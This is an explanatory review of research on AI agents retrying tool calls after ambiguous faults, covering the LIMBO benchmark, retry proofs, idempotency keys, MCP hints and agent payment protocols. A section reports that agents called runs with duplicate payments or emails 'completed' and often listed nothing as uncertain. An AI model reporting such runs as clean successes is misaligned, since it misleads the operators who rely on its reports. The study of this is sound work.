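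Liu and colleagues found that the order of the options can affect a model's decision. They told models that a request had timed out and that a weak check had found nothing, then listed four possible actions. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry 79% of the time when "retry" came first in the list and 97% when it came later. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 56% and 78%. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks, and the researchers don't know why. The prompts didn't explain what a weak check could miss, so the results show how easily presentation sways a model more than how well it follows a clear rule.

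### Duplicates reported as completed

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported "completed" in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A manager reading such a report would have no reason to look for a second email or charge.

The reports were reasonable after a redelivery, because the agent had sent one request and received one success message. But in the late-commit cases, the agent had seen a timeout and repeated the write without being able to rule out that the original would also take effect, so it could have listed the operation as uncertain. The 90% figure covers both situations, which makes it a better measure of how little the reports reveal about duplicates than of the agents' honesty.

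*RECEIPT* (2026), a study of what happens when agents run commands, uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that fails verification. It notes that a command can return a success code without performing the requested action. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describes a similar problem in 507 simulated business workflows. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after making valid changes to the company's records, so a clean ending was weak evidence that the job had been done correctly. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, but its score fell to 47.5% when it had to succeed in all 20 attempts at a task.

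Li also looked at whether agents take more care with actions they can't undo. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could easily be chance. The results give no sign of extra caution, but they are too imprecise to show that agents treat both kinds of write alike.

### Predictions made in advance

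Li preregistered six predictions by recording them before the main experiment. This makes it harder to present a chance pattern as an expected result.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Writes with no key and a delayed or missing check produce more duplicates | Supported |
| The contract explains more variation than the model, and the harness explains at least 10% | Supported for the contract across all faults; not supported for the harness |
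| Delayed checks lead to more duplicates than immediate ones | Supported |
| Agents repeat irreversible and reversible writes equally often without checking | Inconclusive |
| More than 20% of runs with duplicates end as "completed" with nothing listed as uncertain | Supported (80%) |
| A protective layer around the tools cuts duplicates to 2% or less in every harness | Not supported with the original tools |

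Several of the best-known results are exploratory because Li added the analyses after preregistration. These analyses include the split between faults that a check can and can't resolve, the experiment with keys on every write, the removal of the "exactly once" sentence, and a test of longer waiting times.

The key experiment was exploratory, but this weakens it little because Li changed only one thing and got a large effect that theory predicts. The 53% and 81% shares deserve more caution. The planned analysis pooled all the faults and attributed only 9% of the explained variation to the model. Splitting the faults makes sense, since the difference between them follows from how the requests fail, but anyone who quotes only the 81% is quoting a result that Li hadn't planned to calculate.

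### What LIMBO can't tell a company

LIMBO measures what agents do after a fault, so its rates don't measure how often a deployed agent makes a duplicate, which also depends on how common each fault is. If *w*ᵢ is the share of a company's faults that are of type *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the duplicate rate for that type, the average duplicate rate per fault is the sum of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all types.

If lost replies, late commits and redeliveries are equally common, the frontier models' average rate is (0.5 + 56 + 74)/3, or about 44%. If 90% of the faults are lost replies, 9% are late commits and 1% are redeliveries, the average falls to about 6%. Few companies know their own mix of faults. The 28% average in the key experiment also depends on the mix, which Li chose.

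The services are simulated too. Real mail and billing services may be slower, have less accurate documentation or fail in several ways at once. The jobs are short or medium in length, so they don't test whether an agent forgets an earlier payment after hours of work.

The number of runs also makes the results look more precise than they are, because all the runs use only 12 kinds of job. Li corrects for this with an effective sample size:

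*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the average number of runs per kind of job, and *ρ* measures how similar runs of the same kind of job are. In the main experiment, each model had about 69 runs for a typical fault, so *m* is 5.75. If *ρ* is 0.2, those 69 runs give as much information as 35 independent ones. This is why the interval for GPT-6 Astra's 25% late-commit rate is as wide as 13% to 42%.

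Li, the only author, works for Microsoft, which makes MAI-Code, one of the models tested, and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. The results don't favor either product, since MAI-Code was one of the weakest models and Copilot CLI performed much like the other harnesses. Li planned to release the code and data on publication, which would let other researchers check the results.

### Two related benchmarks

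Li took the idea of paired worlds from Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026). According to Li, Sun tested five models on 81 software engineering scenarios. Each scenario had two versions with the same timeout, one where the action had happened and one where it hadn't. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the status or had a key that stayed the same.

This seems much worse than the 0.5% Li measured for lost replies, but Li's agents could check most of their writes, and their instructions explicitly asked for each action to happen once. Both studies suggest that models behave much better when they have a useful way to recover. Sun's scenarios don't include delayed checks or half-finished batches, and Liu and colleagues describe pending requests as their own addition to Sun's design. Sun's results therefore provide little evidence about the late commits that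 caused frontier models the most trouble.

The other benchmark, IdempotencyBench (2026) by Sanjana Gopnal Swamy, like LIMBO, keeps a hidden record of effects and compares several ways of retrying. Li reports that its results come from scripted agents, which follow fixed rules. These results can show what a retry rule leads to, but not how often a language model would choose it.

Swamy argues that exactly-once behaviour comes from the system that carries out the actions, and that prompts can't provide it. Swamy also finds that keys protect only if they stay the same across retries. Li's experiments with real models confirm the finding about keys, and they support the argument about exactly-once behaviour in cases of late commits and redelivery. When replies were lost, though, the choice of model and a sentence in the instructions made a clear difference.

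### Agents that don't retry, and newer models

*AGIBenchmark* (November 2026) found the opposite mistake, which would leave many suppliers unpaid if the task were paying invoices. It also gave agents ambiguous replies in paired worlds, one where the operation had taken effect and one where it hadn't. Agents reached their goal in 67 of 180 runs in the first and 14 of 180 in the second, compared with 70 of 180 under normal conditions.

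LIMBO's agents completed 99% of jobs when the request had never run. The two benchmarks use different tasks, which could account for much of the gap. *AGIBenchmark*'s agents also seem to have checked less. They received an ambiguous reply in 310 runs, and successfully called a designated checking tool before repeating the operation in only 60 of them. This count is rough because it relies on tool names and can miss other ways of checking.

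The same model can avoid duplicates in one test and often make them in another. GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, which avoids duplicates but may leave the work undone. In LIMBO, it made duplicates in 65% of late-commit runs. Liu and colleagues asked for one decision, while LIMBO gave the agent a job to finish and allowed up to 40 tool calls. They caution that the tasks and settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differ.

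The models Li tested were current in September 2026, and a limited search up to early December found no LIMBO results for newer ones. The results for OpenAI's models give some idea of what to expect. The late-commit rate was 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 46% for GPT-6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra, and newer models might reduce it further by asking the operator more often. All three had a redelivery rate of 74%, which no model can lower without a change to the tools.

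## Checking, waiting or stopping before a retry

After a payment request times out, an agent that checks for the payment before retrying may not find it if the first request is still pending. The agent then needs an idempotency key, more time, or help from someone who can see the request's status at the payment service.

### An empty result and a pending payment

Suppose the payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys and the harness waits 30 seconds for a reply. The agent has the same experience whether the first request got lost or is merely slow:

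| Second | What happens on the agent's side | Supplier's total if the request got lost | Supplier's total if the request is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent requests the $500 payment | $0 | $0 |
| 30 | The request times out | $0 | $0 |
| 35 | The agent looks for the payment and finds nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 40 | The agent sends the request again and gets a receipt | $500 | $500 |
| 90 | The agent has already reported the job as completed | $500 | $1,000 |

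Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay pending. The proof compares two worlds in which a write without key support times out at *t*₀. The request never runs in the first world and runs at *t*₀ + *δ* in the second. Query results may lag by *λ*. Let *π* be any recovery policy that depends only on what the agent observes, and suppose *π* always finishes the job within time *T* in the first world.

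1. In the first world, the original request never pays anyone, so *π* can finish the job only by sending it again, at the latest at *t*₀ + *T*.
2. Now let *δ* in the second world be longer than *T* + *λ*. Until *π* retries, every query returns the same answer as in the first world.
3. Since *π* depends only on observations, it also retries in the second world.
4. The original request then runs at *t*₀ + *δ*, and the supplier has two payments.

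Acting at random doesn't help. By the same argument, a policy that finishes the job in the first world with probability *q* creates a duplicate in the second with probability at least *q*.

The condition that *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ* is stricter than necessary. The original payment first shows up in a query at *t*₀ + *δ* + *λ*. Until then the two worlds look identical, so any retry can be a duplicate. The patient agent in the previous section sent a duplicate email this way, because it retried before the original had appeared in the Sent folder.

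### Repeating the request with one key

Li's second proposition covers services that accept keys. The agent sends the request with a key and repeats it with the same key until the service acknowledges it. Exactly one payment takes effect, because the agent keeps trying until the service confirms the payment, and the service acts on only one request per key. If a retry overtakes a slow original, the service makes the payment when the retry arrives and ignores the original.

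The proof depends on the service honouring the key. *UndoBench* tested this with two small Llama models on 12 workflows in which a write succeeded but its acknowledgement was lost. Simple retries produced duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching a key to every write reduced this only to 45%, because three of the workflows used services that recognised keys. Those three had no duplicates, while five workflows without any protection had a duplicate in every trial. Keeping a log on the agent's side still left duplicates in 52% of trials, because the log couldn't show whether the service had acted.

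A service can also accept keys but mishandle them. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that decides whether agents may act and records each decision. It saves the decision in one database transaction and completes the key's record in another. If an error occurs between the two, the system releases the key, and a retry with the same key can then create a second decision record. The researchers found this by reading the code rather than by observing a duplicate, but the kind of error that could trigger it occurred once in their tests.

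Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment software, states that the longest possible delay between attempts must not exceed the time the provider keeps the key. If an agent asks a person before retrying, the key may expire before the answer arrives.

### How long to wait

Waiting is an alternative to keys if the agent knows the longest time *Δ* that a request can stay pending. The agent waits until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* and checks again. If it still finds nothing, the request never ran and a retry is safe. According to Li, few services publish such a limit.

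Li tested this approach with four models and a tool wrapper. When a model repeated a write whose outcome was unknown, the wrapper held the repeat until an assumed time limit had passed, allowing for any documented query lag. It then checked for the original write and sent the repeat only if it found nothing.

In one set of runs, the original took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In another, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours. Success in this table means that the agent finished the job without duplicates:

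| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Success, varied delay | Average time per run, varied delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
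| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, plus a guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The guard is a wrapper that attaches keys and checks before repeating a write. With the 90-second delay, a two-minute wait did better than keys, because agents didn't always use them correctly. If a payment company guaranteed that it would complete or reject every request within two minutes, waiting would be a good solution.

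Long delays are much harder to cover. Li drew the varied delays from a log-uniform distribution, under which a delay is as likely to fall between one and two minutes as between 30 minutes and an hour. The chance that a request takes effect within *Δ* seconds is

ln(*Δ*/40) / ln(7,200/40).

A one-hour wait would cover 87% of requests, although the figure was 82% in the sample of delays that Li used. Covering 99% would take about 114 minutes. A two-hour wait would cover all of them because the simulation had no longer delays, but an agent using a real service wouldn't know the longest possible delay.

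Waiting is slower than using keys even when the delays are known exactly. Li also tested a wrapper that had access to the time each pending request would take effect, so it waited only as long as necessary. It succeeded in 99% of runs with varied delays, but the average run took 19.5 minutes.

### Putting the check in software

Li then compared several ways of handling retries across a wider range of faults, including lost replies, misleading errors and redelivery. These are averages for four models with the original tools, most of which didn't accept keys:

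| What Li added | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Up to three hidden retries after an error | 50% |
| Advice in the prompt about checking and keys | 75% |
| An automatic check before an identical retry | 72% |
| The guard | 76% |
| The guard, with access to the true current state | 80% |
| The guard, with access to pending requests too | 87% |

Hidden retries created duplicates before the model could check. The last two rows use information that no real wrapper would have, so 87% is the most that agent-side software could achieve with these tools. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from redelivery to services without keys. When every service accepted keys, the ordinary guard reached 99%.

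Besides checking, the guard attaches a key where the service accepts one, checks again after any documented lag, and blocks a repeat it can't verify, telling the model to ask the operator. It also tells the model when an outcome is unknown. This helped the weakest of the four models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, whose success rate rose from 59% to 76%, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%.

GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse with the guard, falling from 79% to 76%. The guard's message said it would verify before any identical retry. In late-commit runs, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often (3% of the time, down from 12%) and checked and retried more often (88%, up from 59%). Its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard couldn't detect pending requests either.

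Li concludes that the promise of a check discouraged the model from asking for help, and suggests stating the uncertainty without promising to resolve it. This is plausible, but Li tested removing the message only on the two models that the guard helped most, and removing it did not change their duplicate rate.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, reports a much larger benefit from checking. Their wrapper sends each request with a key. After an ambiguous error, it waits and checks whether the action had its intended effect. It retries only if the check shows that the action didn't happen, and at most once.

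They tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls could time out after the service had received them, the results were:

| Task | Duplicates without the wrapper | Duplicates with it | Success without the wrapper | Success with it |
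|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

A run counted as successful if its final records were correct, even if it contained a duplicate. Each percentage comes from 25 runs, so the fall from 72% to 20% is a drop from 18 runs to 5.

The comparison favors the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry failed calls without checking and not to use keys. The experiment therefore shows how harmful blind retries are, but not how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks. Li rebuilt the check-before-retry method and found that it barely changed the average success rate. It raised MAI-Code's rate from 59% to 62% and left Claude Opus 5.5's unchanged.

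Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. In a separate test on the customer task, it succeeded in about 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full method. They consider the two comparable and credit most of the benefit to the check. Never retrying probably did little harm here because the simulated timeouts happened after the service had received the request. If most timeouts came from requests that were lost before reaching the service, an agent that never retried would leave many suppliers unpaid.

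Weaker models have the most to gain from automatic checks. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models tasks in which a write returned a 500 error that didn't reveal whether the write had taken effect. The weaker models failed 34% of the tasks they had passed without the error.

### Simple rules and planning

Liu and colleagues formalize a stricter rule that allows a retry only when it can't cause harm. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the first request has ended without an effect in every case that fits the evidence. An empty result from a weak check fits three cases: the request never ran, it is still pending, or it succeeded but the payment isn't visible yet. An unprotected retry creates a duplicate in the last two cases, so the rule forbids it, even though stopping leaves the supplier unpaid if the request never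 ran.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, apply a similar rule to a whole job. Their software keeps a list of all the states that fit the evidence so far and blocks any action that could add a violation, such as a duplicate, in any of those states. The agent can choose among the remaining actions, such as checking, waiting, retrying, undoing a step or handing the job to a person. A job counts as complete only if the evidence proves that it ended safely.

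The first experiment compared ways of choosing the next action in 37 simulated cases, without a language model. One method was a planner that looked up to six decisions ahead. The others included fixed rules, such as making informative checks before continuing. The planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 cases. The planner spent 188 units in simulated fees and took 9.5 seconds of computing time, while one set of rules spent 192 units and took 0.14 seconds.

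In a second test, two small language models chose the actions, with and without the planner's recommendations. The same safety rule blocked harmful choices in both conditions. With recommendations, the models completed 30 of 58 cases, including all nine that they completed without recommendations. They proposed 123 unsafe actions with recommendations and 317 without.

This shows that small models benefit from being told what to do next. It doesn't show that the advice has to come from a planner, because Zhu and colleagues didn't test recommendations from the simple rules, which had matched the planner in the first test. Their software also starts with a complete list of possible outcomes and delays, which a company wouldn't have for a real payment service. If the list omits what actually happened, the safety rule can allow a harmful action.

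### When a retry is worth the risk

The strict rule forbids an unprotected retry as long as the first request might still be pending, however unlikely that is. A company might instead accept a small risk of a duplicate to avoid leaving a supplier unpaid. Let *p* be the probability that the first request took effect or still will, *D* the cost of a duplicate, and *M* the cost of a missing payment. If a retry is sure to work, the expected costs are:

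- **Retry:** *pD*, because the retry creates a duplicate if the first request also takes effect.
- **Stop:** (1 − *p*)*M*, because the payment is missing if the first request never takes effect.

Retrying is cheaper when *pD* < (1 − *p*)*M*, which means

*p* < *M*/(*M* + *D*).

Suppose the company can't recover a duplicate payment, so *D* is $500, and a missing payment leads to a $50 late fee. The threshold is 50/550, or about 9%. The agent should retry only if there is less than a 9% chance that the first request has worked or will work.

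The threshold can be very different for other actions. If a duplicate receipt costs the company $1 in annoyance and a missing one costs $5, the threshold is 83%. After identical timeouts, the agent might therefore sensibly resend the emailed receipt but not the payment. If a valid key protects the retry, *D* is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the agent should retry.

Finding no record of the action lowers *p*, but often not enough to justify a retry. Suppose that when a payment service times out, the payment has completed in 90% of cases, the request is still pending in 5%, and the request never ran in the other 5%. Before checking, *p* is 95%. If the agent checks a source that updates immediately and finds no payment, only the last two possibilities remain, and *p* is 50%.

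Now suppose the agent waits an hour and checks again. If 18% of pending requests take longer than an hour, as in Li's sample, *p* falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 5), or about 15%. This is still above 9%, so the agent shouldn't retry the $500 payment.

The calculation can allow for a retry that might fail. If the retry works with probability *s*, whatever happened to the first request, the expected harm from a duplicate becomes *spD* and the expected benefit becomes *s*(1 − *p*)*M*. The *s* cancels out, so the threshold stays the same.

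Other assumptions matter more. The rule requires a reasonable estimate of *p*, which few companies have. The costs also have to reflect what happens later. If an accountant will find and pay any missed invoice the next morning, *M* is only the cost of a day's delay, and the threshold falls. The rule minimises average cost, so a company that couldn't absorb one very large duplicate should use the strict rule instead.

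### When to ask a person

Suppose a person can find out what happened at a cost of *H*, which includes their time and the delay. Asking is the cheapest option when *H* is less than both *pD* and (1 − *p*)*M*. If *H* is $10 in the invoice example, the agent should:

- retry if *p* is below 2%,
- ask if *p* is between 2% and 80%,
- stop if *p* is above 80%.

After the first empty check, when *p* is 50%, the expected cost is $250 for retrying, $25 for stopping and $10 for asking. Asking is most valuable at the 9% threshold, where retrying and stopping both have an expected cost of *DM*/(*D* + *M*), or about $45. If asking costs more than about $45, it is never the best choice.

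A model may not apply such a rule by itself. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Two asked for help half the time only when their accuracy fell to about 54%, while four did so even when it was above 91%. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested.

Explaining how bad a mistake was compared with asking helped when the models could also reason at length. When a mistake was four times as bad as asking, this raised the share of correct choices from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5 mini. These models are smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, and the tests didn't involve retries. But the results are a good reason to have the harness calculate the threshold instead of leaving it to the model's judgement.

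The drawbacks of asking a person also depend on how many other agents need that person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with separate costs for interrupting the person, getting an answer and delaying the task. They prove that the best order for answering questions can't be found by looking at each agent separately. In simulations, their method for coordinating the agents reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

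Wang and colleagues studied agents with incomplete instructions, but one of their ideas also applies to failed payments. An agent can ask about a missing payment early, work on other invoices while it waits for an answer, and withdraw the question if the payment appears.

The person also needs better information than the agent has. By the time Li's simulated operator answers, a request that takes effect at 90 seconds has already gone through. But an employee who checks the same payment list a minute after the timeout could make the same mistake as the agent.

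Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff list the original requests, the known effects, what remains uncertain, the unfinished work and the actions still allowed. For the invoice, the agent should report when it requested the $500 payment, which key it used, when that key expires, what its checks found, and that it hasn't yet emailed the receipt.

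## Building keys into agent tools and payment protocols

An agent can report which key it used for a payment only if it or its harness saved the key before sending the request. In an ordinary payment program, the developer decides in advance which requests share a key. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so the harness needs a rule for recognising when two tool calls are attempts at the same action.

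### Four ways to make a key

The simplest method is to let the model write the key as one of the tool call's parameters. The model must then copy the same string into every retry, but Li's agents sometimes changed it.

A harness can instead compute the key from the call's arguments with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Identical text produces the same code. But software may list the same fields in a different order, so the harness must put them in a standard order before hashing them. AdCP, a protocol for advertising agents, does this when it compares the contents of two requests.

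The time-bucket formula in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* combines the arguments (the payload) with the agent's ID and a block of time:

*k* = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, timestamp bucket)

Including the agent ID means that a second agent that takes over the same invoice gets a different key.

Alternatively, the harness can create one key per intended action and save it before the first attempt. Munjal recommends this timing in slides for a conference on agent tools. In the Foojay article, Kaithapuram's key includes a run identifier, which the software assigns when it plans a step and reuses for every retry. A later run of the same step that isn't a retry gets a new identifier.

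The table compares the four methods, assuming that the service accepts keys and still has the original one stored:

| Key | Reworded email | Retry after the bucket changes | Restored run | Genuine second purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Duplicate unless the model copies the old key | Duplicate unless the model copies the old key | Duplicate if the model writes a new key | Goes through if the model writes a new key |
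| Hash of the arguments | Duplicate | No duplicate | Duplicate if the model changes any argument | Wrongly blocked |
| Hash with a time bucket | Duplicate | Duplicate | Duplicate if the bucket or any argument has changed | Wrongly blocked if it falls in the same bucket |
| Saved by the harness | No duplicate if the harness resends the saved text | No duplicate | No duplicate if the key is stored outside the checkpoint | Goes through as a new action |

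No bucket length prevents both duplicate purchases and the blocking of genuine repeat purchases. With a bucket of length *W*, a retry after a delay *d* shorter than *W* gets a new key with probability *d*/*W*. Two genuine, identical purchases separated by a gap *g* shorter than *W* share a key with probability 1 − *g*/*W*, and the second is then blocked. With ten-minute buckets, a retry after one minute creates a duplicate 10% of the time, and a second purchase after four minutes fails 60% of the time. Hour-long buckets reduce the duplicates to about 2% but block 93% of the second purchases.

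Kaithapuram's key also contains a hash of the arguments, so a reworded email would still get a new key. The harness can prevent this by resending the saved request word for word, as it can after a restore. This also avoids the error that many services return when a request reuses an old key with new contents.

The harness still has to recognize when two tool calls have the same purpose. If it creates a new key for each call, the model's second attempt to pay invoice 1047 looks like a new action. The harness can avoid this by naming the action "pay invoice 1047" and refusing to create another action with that name. If the company pays an invoice in instalments, the name also needs an instalment number.

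Many purchases have no existing number to use as a key. If an employee asks an agent to order printer paper, the harness can create an order record when it receives the request and attach a key to that record. But if the employee sends the same request again ten minutes later, the harness has to ask whether they want more paper.

### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The harness contains an MCP client, which sends tool calls to an MCP server that runs the tools. The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026.

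A server can attach hints to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains what they mean and what a client should assume when a hint is missing:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Calling the tool again with the same arguments is safe | False |

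A fourth hint covers whether the tool interacts with outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them won't automatically retry a payment tool that has no hints. However, many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

An action can be irreversible without being destructive. Sending an email can't be undone, but it only adds a message, so a developer could correctly mark an email tool as non-destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would then let an agent send a duplicate receipt without asking anyone.

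The hints can also be wrong, because the server's developer may be mistaken or dishonest. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust.

The Model Context Protocol blog distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. If a label is useful only when it is true, the blog recommends enforcing the property elsewhere, for example in the software that runs the tool. The same post lists "Safe to retry on failure" as a use of idempotentHint. Relying on the hint for retries is reasonable when the tool runs on a company's own server, where the developer can check the code. For a $500 payment through someone else's server, a retry is safe only if the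 hint is true, so the company needs a contract.

Even an accurate hint covers only calls with the same arguments. If the model rewords an email, the hint no longer applies.

### What happens when an MCP connection breaks

MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key, and a request's ID can't serve as one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed a feature that let a client reconnect and collect missed messages. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client now has to send the request again under a new ID.

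The original request may still be running after the connection closes. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat a closed connection as a cancellation and to send no more messages about the request, but it only recommends that the server stop work "as soon as practical". If the server has already called the payment service, the $500 payment can still go through, and the server cannot deliver the receipt.

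The July version also lets any copy of a server handle any request without shared storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which makes large services easier to run. But a payment tool that uses keys to detect retries still needs shared storage, because a retry may reach a different copy of the server than the first attempt did.

For slow jobs, an optional extension lets the server return a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress. If the reply containing the identifier is lost, the client can't look up the task, because the redesigned extension no longer includes a command for listing tasks.

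Developers can work around the missing field by having the tool accept a key as an ordinary parameter, as in Munjal's example of a refund tool. The model would normally fill in that parameter, so the harness should replace the model's value with the saved key.

A developer can also split the payment into two tools. The first creates a draft payment and returns its identifier without moving any money. The second uses that identifier to pay the draft. If the first tool's reply is lost, a retry only creates an extra, unused draft. If the second tool's reply is lost, the harness repeats the request with the same identifier, and the server can recognise the repeat. MCP's documentation recommends a similar arrangement for shopping baskets, although there the model has to keep track of the identifier.

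### Proposals for a standard key

*wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a demonstration posted in March, added an optional key to MCP tool calls and let the client retry a set number of times with the same key after a timeout. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the software library couldn't add a field that the MCP specification didn't contain. The maintainer said that MCP's developers had already postponed keys to a future proposal and assigned them to a working group, but that nobody had filed that proposal.

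There is little sign of progress since then. The Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October 2026, contains none on idempotency keys. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November doesn't list keys or a retry rule among its priorities. The next release, set for 30 March 2027, could still include a standard key because the roadmap allows for unlisted work.

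In May 2026, the US National Security Agency also warned in its security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it entirely.

### Can one approval pay twice?

Payment protocols for agents are designed to show that a buyer authorised a purchase. This is different from recognising a repeated purchase, but a narrow approval can also limit how often an agent pays.

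Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes ACP, a standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. ACP can give the agent a token to use in place of the buyer's card details. According to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, each token specifies one merchant, one checkout session, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The only type currently available is "one_time". Checkout.com, a payment company, calls these tokens "single-use" in *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the documentation for its version.

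The same token therefore shouldn't pay $500 twice. But the idempotency key is optional when requesting a token, so a retry without a key could create a second token for the same checkout, and the buyer might pay twice unless the merchant notices the first payment. If the agent starts a new checkout after a timeout, the merchant no longer has a shared checkout linking the two payments.

ACP also uses keys for the checkout itself. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to test this before launch by repeating the requests that create and complete a checkout. Repeating a request with the same key should return the same result, and reusing the key with different contents should produce a 409 error. In the IETF's draft standard, however, 409 means the first request is still running. A harness that responds to every 409 by waiting and retrying would keep getting the same error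 from an ACP merchant, so it also has to read the accompanying message.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, relies on signed approvals called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs a description of the purchase, and the mandates contain a hash of it. If the buyer is present, they approve that exact purchase. A second copy of the mandate contains the same hash, so it is easy to recognise. A new checkout needs a new approval.

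In AP2, a buyer who will be absent signs an "open" mandate in advance, which sets limits instead of naming a purchase. The agent then chooses a purchase within those limits and signs for it. The agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. This rule is meant to prevent the agent from using one approval for several purchases.

This rule depends on the agent, which might have crashed and forgotten the earlier purchase. AP2 also requires the merchant to check that the purchase matches the hash and fits the buyer's limits, but neither check would reveal that another merchant had already accepted the same open mandate. The company that supplies the payment credentials is better placed to notice, because it receives a mandate for each purchase.

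After a timeout, the agent has received neither a rejection nor a confirmation, so it can't safely move on to another shop. AP2 leaves the details of requests, including how retries work, to whichever shopping protocol it runs on.

x402, which Coinbase launched in 2025, is designed for paying over HTTP. A service replies to a request with a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment. In the original design for dollar-backed tokens on Ethereum-type networks, the signature covers the payer, the recipient, the exact amount, a time window and a random number called a nonce. The token's software records each used nonce, so resending the same signed payment can't move the money twice. Signing a new payment with a new nonce can.

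The time window gives the agent a safe way to recover when it gets no answer. If the agent waits until the window has closed and then finds that the nonce is unused, the original payment can no longer take effect, so the agent can sign a new one. Few other payment services offer such a firm limit on late commits.

| Protocol | What one approval covers | How the supplier could still receive $1,000 |
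|---|---|---|
| ACP | One checkout with one merchant, up to a maximum amount | The agent gets another token or starts another checkout |
| AP2, buyer present | One exact purchase | The buyer approves a second checkout |
| AP2, buyer absent | Any purchase within the buyer's limits | The agent reuses the open mandate and nobody detects it |
| x402, original design | One transfer of an exact amount to one recipient | The agent signs a second payment |

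All three protocols can prove that an approval existed, but not that the buyer wanted two payments. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The shop, the payment service and the agent's provider may all have accurate records, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The same could happen with a duplicate payment, so the harness should save the invoice number with each approval.

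### The $500 invoice from start to finish

The following design assumes that the payment service keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours and that the email service doesn't accept them. When invoice 1047 arrives, the harness saves two intended actions in its own database:

| Action | Saved request | Key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 1047 | $500 to the supplier | A random string | Planned |
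| Email receipt for invoice 1047 | To be written after payment | None | Planned |

The database rejects a second action with the same name. It is separate from the agent's checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint doesn't erase its action records. If the payment needs a manager's approval, the harness saves the approval with the action.

- **9:00:00:** The model calls the payment tool for invoice 1047. The harness changes the status to "may have been sent", saves it, and then sends the saved request with its key.
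- **9:00:20:** The payment service moves the $500, but its reply goes missing.
- **9:00:30:** The request times out. The harness records the outcome as unknown and then crashes.
- **9:02:00:** A new process restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The model calls the payment tool again, with a new reference.
- **9:02:01:** The harness finds the existing action. It ignores the new reference and resends the saved request with the original key.
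- **9:02:02:** The payment service recognises the key and returns the original receipt. The harness saves the receipt and marks the payment as done.

The supplier has $500. Like the "about to pay" entry described earlier, the status "may have been sent" stays true whenever the crash happens.

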